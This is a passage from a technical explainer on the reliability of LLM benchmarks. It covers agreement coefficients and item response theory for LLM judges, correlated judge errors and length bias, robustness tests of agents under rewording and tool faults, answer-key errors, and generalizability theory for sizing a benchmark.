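| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Numerical marks whose level matters, as with a pass mark | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Numerical marks used only to compare answers | 1.00 |

Weighted kappa compares the size of the disagreements with the size expected by chance. The average squared difference between the two judges' marks is 1. If we paired their marks at random, it would be 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, has the same form, but its expected disagreement is based on all the marks pooled. Alpha also works for unordered categories if every disagreement counts equally. Fleiss's kappa is another option for such categories when there are more than two raters and no missing marks.

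Hedge and colleagues used the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation, which can be applied here with judges in place of sessions. It equals 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.50) = 0.77, where 1.67 is the variance between answers and 0.50 is the variance between judges. The consistency version leaves the variance between judges out of the denominator. Weighted kappa with squared differences estimates the absolute-agreement version, and its value differs from 0.77 here only because there are so few answers.

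If the same judge marks every model, its strictness affects all of them equally, and the consistency version is enough for a ranking. If different judges mark different models, or there is a pass mark, strictness matters and the benchmark builder needs the absolute-agreement version.

### What one judge's verdicts can show

Using several raters costs money, so builders may want a coefficient they can calculate from one judge's verdicts without an answer key. Louis Yiven Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tested three such coefficients.

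Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. A program randomly chose which facts to include in each answer and often replaced an omitted fact with a similar but incorrect sentence, so the correct verdicts were already known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present. Its output was readable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of the verdicts on those were wrong.

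| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.5223 | 0.5231 |
| Φ(λ), pass mark of five facts | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy, pass mark of five facts | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Pass or fail decisions that were correct | 92.8% | 100% |

KR-20, the internal-consistency formula for right-or-wrong items, was almost the same for the judge as for a perfect scorer. The other two coefficients were lower for the perfect scorer. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it is not a probability of being correct. The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer hypothetical checklist and counts chance variation from that sampling as error, even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

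KR-20 can't isolate the judge's effect on scores because it is calculated from a table of answers by checklist facts, all scored by one judge with one prompt. The table can be used to estimate how much the answers differ, how much the facts differ, and how much variation remains, but the judge's errors are mixed into these estimates. If the judge is too lenient throughout one answer, that answer scores higher, which can raise KR-20. Scattered mistakes add to the remaining variation and lower KR-20.

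Both effects occurred here. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it to 0.522. It was therefore partly a coincidence that KR-20 almost exactly matched its error-free value, and with only 13 questions left, the true difference could be as large as 0.07 in either direction.

The simulation is stronger evidence. Each simulated answer had its own chance of containing any given fact, drawn from a range centred on 50%. A wider range made the answers differ more in quality.

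| Width of the range | No judge errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Changing only the choice of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. A judge with twice as many errors can also get nearly the same coefficient (0.45 and 0.46).

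Zhu recommends also calculating every coefficient on error-free verdicts. If the two values are close, the coefficient is of little use for assessing the judge. Zhu also recommends reporting how often the judge accepts something false and rejects something true. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing facts but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it would let too many answers pass. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the builder can see which lines to rewrite.

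Both remedies need a key for at least a sample of the answers. Without one, a builder can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the verdicts change. This shows how much the judge depends on the wording, but not whether its verdicts are right. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In Zhu's simulations of one such design, the coefficient ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99.

The experiment used only one judge, and the answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word, which probably made the task easier than real marking. Counting the 30 unreadable outputs as errors lowers the share of correct pass or fail decisions from 92.8% to 79.5%. The argument about KR-20 follows from having only one judge and one prompt, so it does not depend on the repeated wording or the unreadable outputs.

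### Item response theory for judges

Zhu criticises the cut-off in Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They treat different versions of the judge's prompt as the items of a test. One version is the original, and the others contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The probability that version p gives answer j a mark of at least k is

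P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where θ is the quality of answer j, a is how sharply version p responds to quality, and b is the quality at which a mark of k or more becomes as likely as not. All versions share the same θ, so the model can separate the effect of the wording from the quality of the answers.

Choi and colleagues calculate two figures for each judge. The first, C_V, compares the prompt versions by how widely quality varies among answers with the same mark, and they accept values up to 0.1. The second is marginal reliability:

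ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

They require at least 0.7 and write that a model with a low ρ "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". None of their seven judges met both standards on every criterion.

This approach improves on a coefficient from one prompt because it varies part of what Zhu says must vary, and it distinguishes a judge that is sensitive to wording from one whose marks are uninformative. It is also reasonable to compare judges on the same answers, as with the helpfulness of replies, where ρ was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. Choi and colleagues do not treat consistency as sufficient. If a judge passes the first stage, they then compare it with people.

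The cut-off is harder to defend. Zhu points out that ρ, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers differ, so the same judge could pass on one set of answers and fail on another. Choi and colleagues' results also suggest that a capable judge can have a low ρ. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of conversations, ρ was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

A high ρ can also mislead. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 for model judges of generated images, but their marks barely correlated with people's. Choi and colleagues conclude that these judges may respond to different aspects of quality than people do. A builder can therefore use ρ to compare judges or rating scales on the same set of answers, but needs human marks or an answer key before rejecting or approving a judge.

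Zhu also discusses work by Feuer and colleagues, who calculated Cronbach's alpha for four judges on a single benchmark. Using the same benchmark removes the effect of the choice of answers, but a judge whose errors cluster could still get a higher alpha than a more accurate judge.

### Judges that are wrong together

Agreement statistics detect errors that differ between raters, but they count an error shared by all raters as agreement. For example, three hypothetical judges that always choose the longer answer would have a kappa of 1, provided that the longer answer sometimes comes first and sometimes second, and adding a fourth judge with the same bias would leave kappa at 1.

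Real judges can share this preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. After the researchers had the summaries rewritten to a fixed length budget, the figure dropped to 57%. The comparisons had no answer key, and a longer summary can cover more of the article, so the preference may have been partly justified.

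Other studies have found weaker or mixed effects. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 in the study of summaries. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding meaningless text to answers produced a bias of 0.547 in a small Qwen model and about 0.13 in a stronger MiniMax model. Builders should therefore test their own judges on their own task, for example by padding some answers with empty sentences and checking whether the marks rise.

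Judges also share errors that have no such obvious cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers for which the correct choice was known. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

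Some of this overlap may come from hard questions, which mislead many judges at once. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, and the correlation among frontier judges hardly changed. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, since they make every correct judge look wrong at once. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels had little effect on the correlation for ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the test doesn't rule out a larger effect on judges that err on only 8%.

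Shared errors can distort a leaderboard too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. This inflation narrows the score gap between weak and strong models. The leaderboard's builder can detect it only by comparing some verdicts with an answer key or careful human marking.

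### When people hold different views

Human labels are not always correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists several possible reasons, including shared training and overly literal reading by the judges and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate these causes.

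People may disagree because they are careless or because they have different standards. Suppose ten people decide whether a blunt reply to a grieving user is acceptable, and six say yes. Perhaps those six would always say yes and the other four always no. Or perhaps all ten are unsure, and each says yes 60% of the time. Two raters would agree about equally often in both cases, but a rater's first and second verdicts would always match in the first case and match only about half the time in the second.

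| | Two different raters agree | A rater agrees with their earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Six always say yes, four always say no | 47% | 100% |
| All ten are unsure | 52% | 52% |

Asking the same raters again after they have forgotten their verdicts can show whether they disagree because they hold different views or because their judgments are noisy. Averaging over more raters reduces noise and gives a better estimate of how many people hold each view, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. A clearer rubric helps if the raters misunderstood the question, but if they understood it and still disagree, a stricter rubric just imposes one group's answer.

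A majority vote hides how much raters disagree. The result is "acceptable" whether they vote ten to none or six to four. A judge that always predicts the majority view would match every result, but it would agree with only 60% of the raters on the reply that split them six to four. Choi and colleagues note that single scores can mask such disagreement, and they mention newer methods that compare a judge with the whole distribution of human ratings.

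For questions of taste, tact or values, benchmark builders can publish the share of raters who chose each verdict and describe who the raters were. If the benchmark needs a single verdict, they should state whose view it represents. If four of ten raters dissent, removing them would raise the agreement coefficient, but the scores would show only how well models satisfy the other six.

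## Testing whether a model holds up when conditions change

Even with careful marking, a benchmark score measures performance on only one wording of each question, with tools working properly. In practice, users word their requests differently, and tools sometimes time out. A robustness test deliberately changes such conditions and measures how much the model's performance changes.

### Running a robustness test

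The tester first lists changes that should not matter. For a chatbot, these might be rewordings, typos or a new order for the answer options. For an agent, they also include tools that fail briefly and databases that return dates in another format.

Someone then has to check that each change leaves the task the same, which is easy to neglect when a language model writes the variations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from its own tests, a question asking for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One casual rewording mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, which gives away part of the reasoning. The only reported filter removed versions shorter than ten characters. A person should compare a sample of rewordings with their originals and check that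 both versions need the same answer and about the same work. For agents that take actions, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) judges equivalence by the end state, such as the same booking in the database, rather than by similar text.

The tester applies every change to every item, because changing only some items would mix the effect of the change with differences in difficulty between items. The tester also needs to rerun the original version, as in a comparison of scaffolds.

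The last choice is how to summarise the results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in five wordings, and gets 80, 79, 81, 80 and 70 right. It answers 58 questions correctly in all five wordings and 7 in none.

| Summary | Value | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | 78% | Estimating performance when users' wording is unknown |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 points | Judging how far one published score depends on its wording |
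| Worst wording | 70% | Comparing with a pass mark |
| Questions right in every wording | 58% | Deciding whether users can word a request as they like |
| Questions whose result changes | 35% | Finding instability that the averages hide |

Changes can also occur together. *ReliabilityBench* varies the number of repeats, the strength of the rewording and the rate of tool faults in one design. Stronger rewording alone lowered the tested agents' success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

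### Fifteen agents under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most detailed of these tests. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of assistant questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Each also did 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer service tasks in τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

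The tests had four main parts:

- five runs of every task, at temperature zero if the model allowed it
- five rewordings of every task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user
- faults such as timeouts and server errors, at a rate of 0.2 per tool call
- altered tool formats, such as renamed fields and a 12-hour clock

The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and they had GPT-4o search the logs for rule violations, such as wrong refunds. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents. Each robustness score below is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1.

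| Score | Lowest agent | Median | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency over five runs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Faults and new formats hardly affected most agents. The agents differed more in how well they handled rewording, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to the same few tool calls however the customer words it, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start a quite different web search.

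The high scores for faults come from a mild test. According to the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retried a failed call up to three times before the agent saw any error. The retries succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so a fault reached the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that made 20 calls per task would meet at least one fault in about 35% of its tasks. The results therefore show that agents cope with occasional errors, but provide little evidence of how they would handle a tool that stays down for an hour.

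Consistency was lower, with a median score of 0.70. For five runs per task, that means 31% to 47% of tasks had mixed results. Even for the most consistent agent, the share was 14% to 20%. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Some of the variation may come from outside the agent, since τ-bench also simulates the customer and web pages change between runs.

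### Working through the formulas

If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that passes 80% of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that passes half the time scores 0. The formula equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1, the same adjustment PABAK makes for two raters. For the first agent, two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.

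With only a few runs, the score comes out too high on average. At p = 0.5, five runs can't split evenly. They split 3 to 2 with probability 20/32, for a score of 0.04, and 4 to 1 with probability 10/32, for a score of 0.36. With probability 2/32, all five agree and the score is 1. The expected score is therefore 0.2, although the true value is 0. For K independent runs, (K × score − 1) / (K − 1) removes this bias from an average over tasks, so the median of 0.70 becomes 0.625. Princeton uses the uncorrected version because the aim is to describe the runs that took place. That is reasonable for comparing agents with five runs each, but not for comparing them with agents that had ten. (The preprint used another formula that gave every mixed task a score of 0, until readers pointed out the error.)

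An agent that always fails gets a perfect robustness score of 1. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, for example, the model solved 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks, yet scored 0.76 for outcome consistency and 1.00 for robustness to both faults and rewording. With 26 tasks, a 20.5% success rate is about five successes per run, so the model had very little accuracy to lose under faults or rewording.

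A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench. A hypothetical agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run has a probability of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 of passing eight in a row. The table compares it with two other hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | All eight runs succeed |
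|---|---|---|---|
| Fails each task 10% of the time | 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| Always fails the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| Always fails everything | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

When an agent's failures are confined to certain tasks, its owner can identify those tasks and give them to a person, which isn't possible when failures may turn up on any task.

Estimating pass^8 without further assumptions takes at least eight runs of each task. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45 = 0.20. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average.

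The robustness ratio has a different weakness, which is that changes on individual tasks can cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in the original wording and 80 in the new one, but fails a completely different 20 tasks each time. The ratio is 1, even though 20 results changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

Not all of those 40 changes come from the wording, however. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would get a different result on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of tasks if the tester ran the original wording again. Testers should therefore report how many answers change in a second run of the original wording alongside any count of changed answers.

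### Why start from engineering?

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill people. Besides the average success rate, engineers in these fields consider whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails in foreseeable ways and keeps the damage small. The researchers found these four concerns under different names in several industries and turned them into twelve metrics. Like operational reliability, these metrics describe one system, so a high score does not show that a ranking would hold with other tasks.

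The researchers did not adopt the engineers' formal definition, which expresses operational reliability as a probability, because it requires three things that are missing for AI agents. The first is agreement on what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The second is a list of the requests and web pages the agent will meet, which nobody can provide. The third is stable operating conditions, since software, data and users change. The researchers describe their metrics as a working tool until the theory is ready, and they note that software engineers also began by counting defects.

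Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more willing to use the classical approach now. They argue that a claim of reliability makes sense if it states the failure, the operating conditions and the evidence, and that engineers can count failures per mile, task-hour or tool call. The evidence stops being valid when the model, prompt or tools change. They count a correct answer from invalid reasoning as a failure, and count a referral to a person as a success if the system makes it after detecting that it lacks support for an answer.

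The two positions suit different cases, so they conflict less than they appear to. An airline whose agent only handles refunds can define a wrong refund, sample real requests and count failures per thousand. A general benchmark such as GAIA has no single group of users to sample requests from.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose rapidly. The researchers' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

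This overall score makes some of the lag likely from the start, because robustness was already near its ceiling and outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. On the tracker, the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

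Predictability, by contrast, tends to rise with accuracy. If an agent always reports full confidence, its predictability score equals its accuracy. The top and bottom agents on the tracker have overall scores of 0.87 and 0.69, and about three quarters of that gap comes from predictability. These examples show that the scores depend on capability, although the researchers describe their dimensions as independent of it. The large shares of mixed results are better evidence of a problem than the slow rise of the average.

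They make a good case that even a very capable model needs a separate reliability test. A perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two 90% agents above. In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say reliability stops being a separate concern at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. An agent with 99.9% accuracy still has only an 82% chance of completing 200 independent tasks without a failure, compared with 99.8% for an agent with 99.999% accuracy.

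The essay also concedes that progress in reliability, though slower than progress in accuracy, may not be slow. Extending the straight-line trend would bring agents to full reliability in three years. The essay doubts this forecast because it expects the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

Another objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users of the metrics can reweight or drop the dimensions that conflict with their purpose. This works for individual scores, but the overall score weights the dimensions equally, so its meaning for any particular buyer is unclear.

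### When the scorer causes the drop

A score can fall after a task is reworded even if the model's answer is still right. τ-bench checks the final state of the database, so the phrasing of the agent's reply makes no difference. GAIA requires an answer that matches the key, with some allowance for formatting. If a casual rewording leads an agent to answer in a different form, it might lose the point. This could be one reason for the larger drops on GAIA.

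*Flaw or Artifact?* shows how much the scoring method can affect a model's apparent sensitivity to the prompt template. When Gemma-2 was scored on ARC-Challenge's school science questions by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge read its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A judge is not always necessary, though. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring code recognises equivalent expressions, model rankings were almost equally consistent across templates with either the code or a judge (correlations of 0.96).

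Average scores can stay steady while individual answers change. The researchers had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all twelve templates. The verdict was the same across all twelve for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA. The paper presents these figures as further evidence that wording has little effect. That is fair for an average score, but on about half the GPQA questions at least one wording changed whether the model was right. The measure is strict, since one different verdict in twelve counts as a change, and the GPQA answers came from a small model.

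### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key can make a capable model look unreliable however a task is worded. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 τ-bench airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, accuracy was higher on the verified tasks and predictability was usually better, but consistency did not reliably improve. A model can fail a task with a wrong key in every run, and the consistency formula gives that a perfect score.

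In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) call a model reliable on a kind of task if it always, or nearly always, answers clear questions of that kind correctly. Developers often retire a benchmark when models score about 95% and blame the remaining errors on bad questions. To test that explanation, the researchers cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks.

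They gave all the questions to several leading models, then read every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as a problem about cows that mentioned ten stalls and later twenty.

| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Questions removed | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
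|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 300 | 27 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 300 | 26 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions explained most of the errors on SVAMP, about half on GSM8K and few on Winograd. All 24 models still made at least one genuine mistake on the cleaned GSM8K questions. These were the models of January 2025, so the counts are out of date, but researchers can use the method on newer models.

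With the bad questions gone, the remaining errors also showed patterns. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, but then rounded up to 738, although 737 was already a whole number. The researchers generated similar problems, and the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. A tester who dismissed the last 5% of errors as noise would have missed both faults.

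The cleaning was incomplete, because a bad question stayed in if every model's answer happened to match the answer key. Even a model that makes no errors on 274 questions could have a true failure rate as high as about 1.1%, the upper end of a 95% interval. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without an error.

### Averaging over wordings to estimate ability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat a benchmark score as evidence about an ability that nobody can observe directly. They note that Vendrow and colleagues use "reliability" in a different sense. Their own starting point is classical test theory, to which they add a term for wording:

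result on a question = true accuracy + effect of the wording + random error

Rerunning the benchmark averages out random error but not the effect of the wording, which is the same in every run. With only one wording, a tester can't separate that effect from true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 70% and a wording that adds 5 points would average 75%, the same as a model with a true accuracy of 75% and a neutral wording. Jo and Wilson assume that wording effects average to zero across all the natural ways of asking a question, so they estimate true accuracy by averaging scores over many rewordings.

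Across 56 combinations of seven small open models and eight tasks, 38 had a score on the original wording that differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points. The original wording raised some models' scores and lowered others', so it could change their ranking. For GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, the difference reached 8 points on a film recommendation task.

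Jo and Wilson estimate the margin of error on the average by repeatedly drawing a random sample of questions, with replacement, and keeping all the wordings of each question together. Extra wordings, like repeated runs, therefore do not count as extra questions. Their other method uses item response theory to choose the most informative questions for each model. It needed 4 to 27% of the questions to reach a similar standard error, but it requires estimating the difficulty of every question beforehand.

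The weak point of both methods is the assumption that the rewordings resemble what users type. If a language model writes rewordings that are clearer than that, the average score will overstate how well the tested model does for those users. The 15-point gap between the original wording and this set of rewordings might therefore be different with another set.

Suppose a model answers a simple question correctly in 15 of 20 wordings. Jo and Wilson would estimate its accuracy on that question at 75%. Because each user sees the result of only one wording, they also recommend publishing the average distance between the individual results and their mean, which here is (15 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.75) / 20 = 0.375. Rabanser and colleagues would count the five failures as a loss of robustness if the model had succeeded with the original wording. Vendrow and colleagues would not consider the model reliable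 on such questions.

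## Finding the sources of variation and sizing the benchmark

Items, judges, prompt wordings and runs all add error to a benchmark score, and a builder who can pay for 1,000 judgments has to decide how to divide them. Most reliability coefficients offer limited help because they deal with one source of error at a time. A builder can't tell from a kappa of 0.6 between judges and a split-half reliability of 0.8 whether to pay for another judge or another hundred items.

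Generalizability theory puts all the facets on one scale. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out for human test scores in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). It has two stages, which NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), from the National Council on Measurement in Education, call the G study and the D study. The G (generalizability) study estimates how much each facet contributes to the variation in scores. The D (decision) study uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. For a benchmark, the steps are:

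1. Choose the object of measurement, usually the model.
2. Cross the facets, so that every judge marks every model's answer to every item.
3. Repeat the runs.
4. Estimate a variance component for each facet and each combination of facets.
5. Calculate the error for other numbers of items, judges, prompts and runs.

### Estimating the components

The invented table of five models and six items is small enough to do by hand. Half of its 30 answers are correct. Each answer differs from that average of 0.5 because of the model's ability, the item's difficulty and a remainder that neither explains. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the standard calculation, which starts from three mean squares:

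- models: 6 × (sum of squared differences between each model's share correct and 0.5) / 4 = 0.417
- items: 5 × (the same sum for the items) / 5 = 0.380
- remainder: sum of squared remainders / 20 = 0.197

Chance alone would spread the models' totals a little, so the first figure is partly noise. Subtracting the remainder corrects for this:

model component = (0.417 − 0.197) / 6 = 0.037

item component = (0.380 − 0.197) / 5 = 0.037

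Differences between models therefore account for only 14% of the variance in single answers. Averaging over six items divides the remainder by six, so reliability is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.197/6) = 0.53. This equals Cronbach's alpha for the same table, because alpha is the special case where items are the only facet. With more facets, a statistics package can fit a mixed model, which also handles missing answers.

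### Why the runs need repeating

The remainder combines stable differences in how well each model handles particular items with chance variation between runs. Only M2 solved item 5, although M1 had a higher total. M2 may be unusually good at that item, or it may have solved it by luck. A single run can't distinguish the two, because the score is 1 either way. If M2 solves the item in nine of ten reruns, its advantage is stable. If it solves the item in only two, the first result was mostly luck.

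If the remainder were all luck, running the same six items four times would raise reliability from 0.53 to 0.82. If it were all stable quirks, the extra runs would not change reliability, and only new items would raise it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from rerunning models and the noise from the choice of questions on many benchmarks that need no judge. When two models answered the same questions, the noise from rerunning them was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two typical models had to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis treated their results as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

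Repeating runs makes sense when the supply of items is fixed, as it is for HumanEval. If more items are available, adding a new item is more useful than rerunning an old one because it averages out differences between items as well as random variation between runs. The G study still needs some repeated runs, since the two sources of variation can't be estimated separately without them.

### Relative and absolute error

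Because a judge's strictness matters for a pass mark but not for a ranking by that judge alone, generalizability theory defines two kinds of error. Let V be a variance component, with m for model, i for item, j for judge and e for variation between runs, and let n be the number of items, judges or runs. Then

relative error = V_mi/n_i + V_mj/n_j + V_mij/(n_i n_j) + V_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

absolute error = relative error + V_i/n_i + V_j/n_j + V_ij/(n_i n_j)

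Relative error contains only effects that differ between models, such as a judge's liking for one model's style (V_mj). Absolute error adds the effects that all models share. Each has its own coefficient:

Eρ² = V_m / (V_m + relative error)

Φ = V_m / (V_m + absolute error)

The same analysis applies to prompts as to judges. On the invented Benchmark C, where rewording the prompt lowered every model's score by 20 points, the variance is 10 between models and 200 between the two wordings. So Eρ² is 10/10 = 1.00, while Φ for a single wording is 10/210 = 0.05. If the rewording had lowered some models' scores more than others, the relative error would also have included a model-by-prompt term.

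*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and each judged all the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 9.0 and GPT-5.2 gave 7.6, a difference in strictness that would not by itself change a ranking. But the small Qwen model scored all five models within 0.15 points of each other, with itself tied for first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread them over 2.7 points and put Qwen last, a disagreement that more questions would not have resolved.

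### Calculating what a design would achieve

Suppose that a pilot study marks answers out of 100, with one run of each, and finds these components: model 4, model-by-item 30, model-by-judge 1 and residual 60. The residual includes V_mij and V_e together. With one judge and 100 items,

relative error = 30/100 + 1/1 + 60/(100 × 1) = 1.9

Eρ² = 4 / (4 + 1.9) = 0.68

The builder can now compare designs without running them. The last column gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two models' scores that would be significant at the 5% level. It equals 1.96 × √(2 × relative error). The factor of 2 is there because both scores contain error.

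| Items | Judges | Judgments per model | Eρ² | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.68 | 3.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.75 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 2.9 points |
| No limit | 1 | No limit | 0.80 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3, all marking every answer | 300 | 0.83 | 2.5 points |
| 300 | 3, each marking a third of the items | 300 | 0.86 | 2.2 points |

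With one judge, reliability cannot exceed 0.80, because the number of items does not appear in the model-by-judge term. If a judge scores M1 higher because of its style, it will still do so on the thousandth question. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that all error averages out over items, so it would predict 0.95 for 1,000 items.

The term "minimum detectable difference" slightly overstates what a benchmark can detect. If two models truly differ by 3.8 points, the design in the first row will show a significant gap only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 5.5 points for the gap to be significant four times in five.

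The last row of the table rotates the judges, as in *CyclicJudge*, instead of having all of them mark everything. For a ranking, the same judge has to mark every model's answer to a given item, so that its strictness cancels out. Zhu and colleagues tested a version in which the judges took turns marking repeated answers to the same questions. With five judgments per question, one randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about which model came first in 51% of their resamples, compared with 27% when all five judges marked one answer to each question and 20% with rotation. Rotation needs no more judgments, but it needs more answers from the models, which is expensive if each answer is a long agent task.

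### How reliable are judged benchmarks?

Anand carried out a study of this kind on 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each), with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored each system three times from 0 to 5, using a general rubric, on random items from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2). A fourth set contained items that Anand had chosen because systems scored differently on them.

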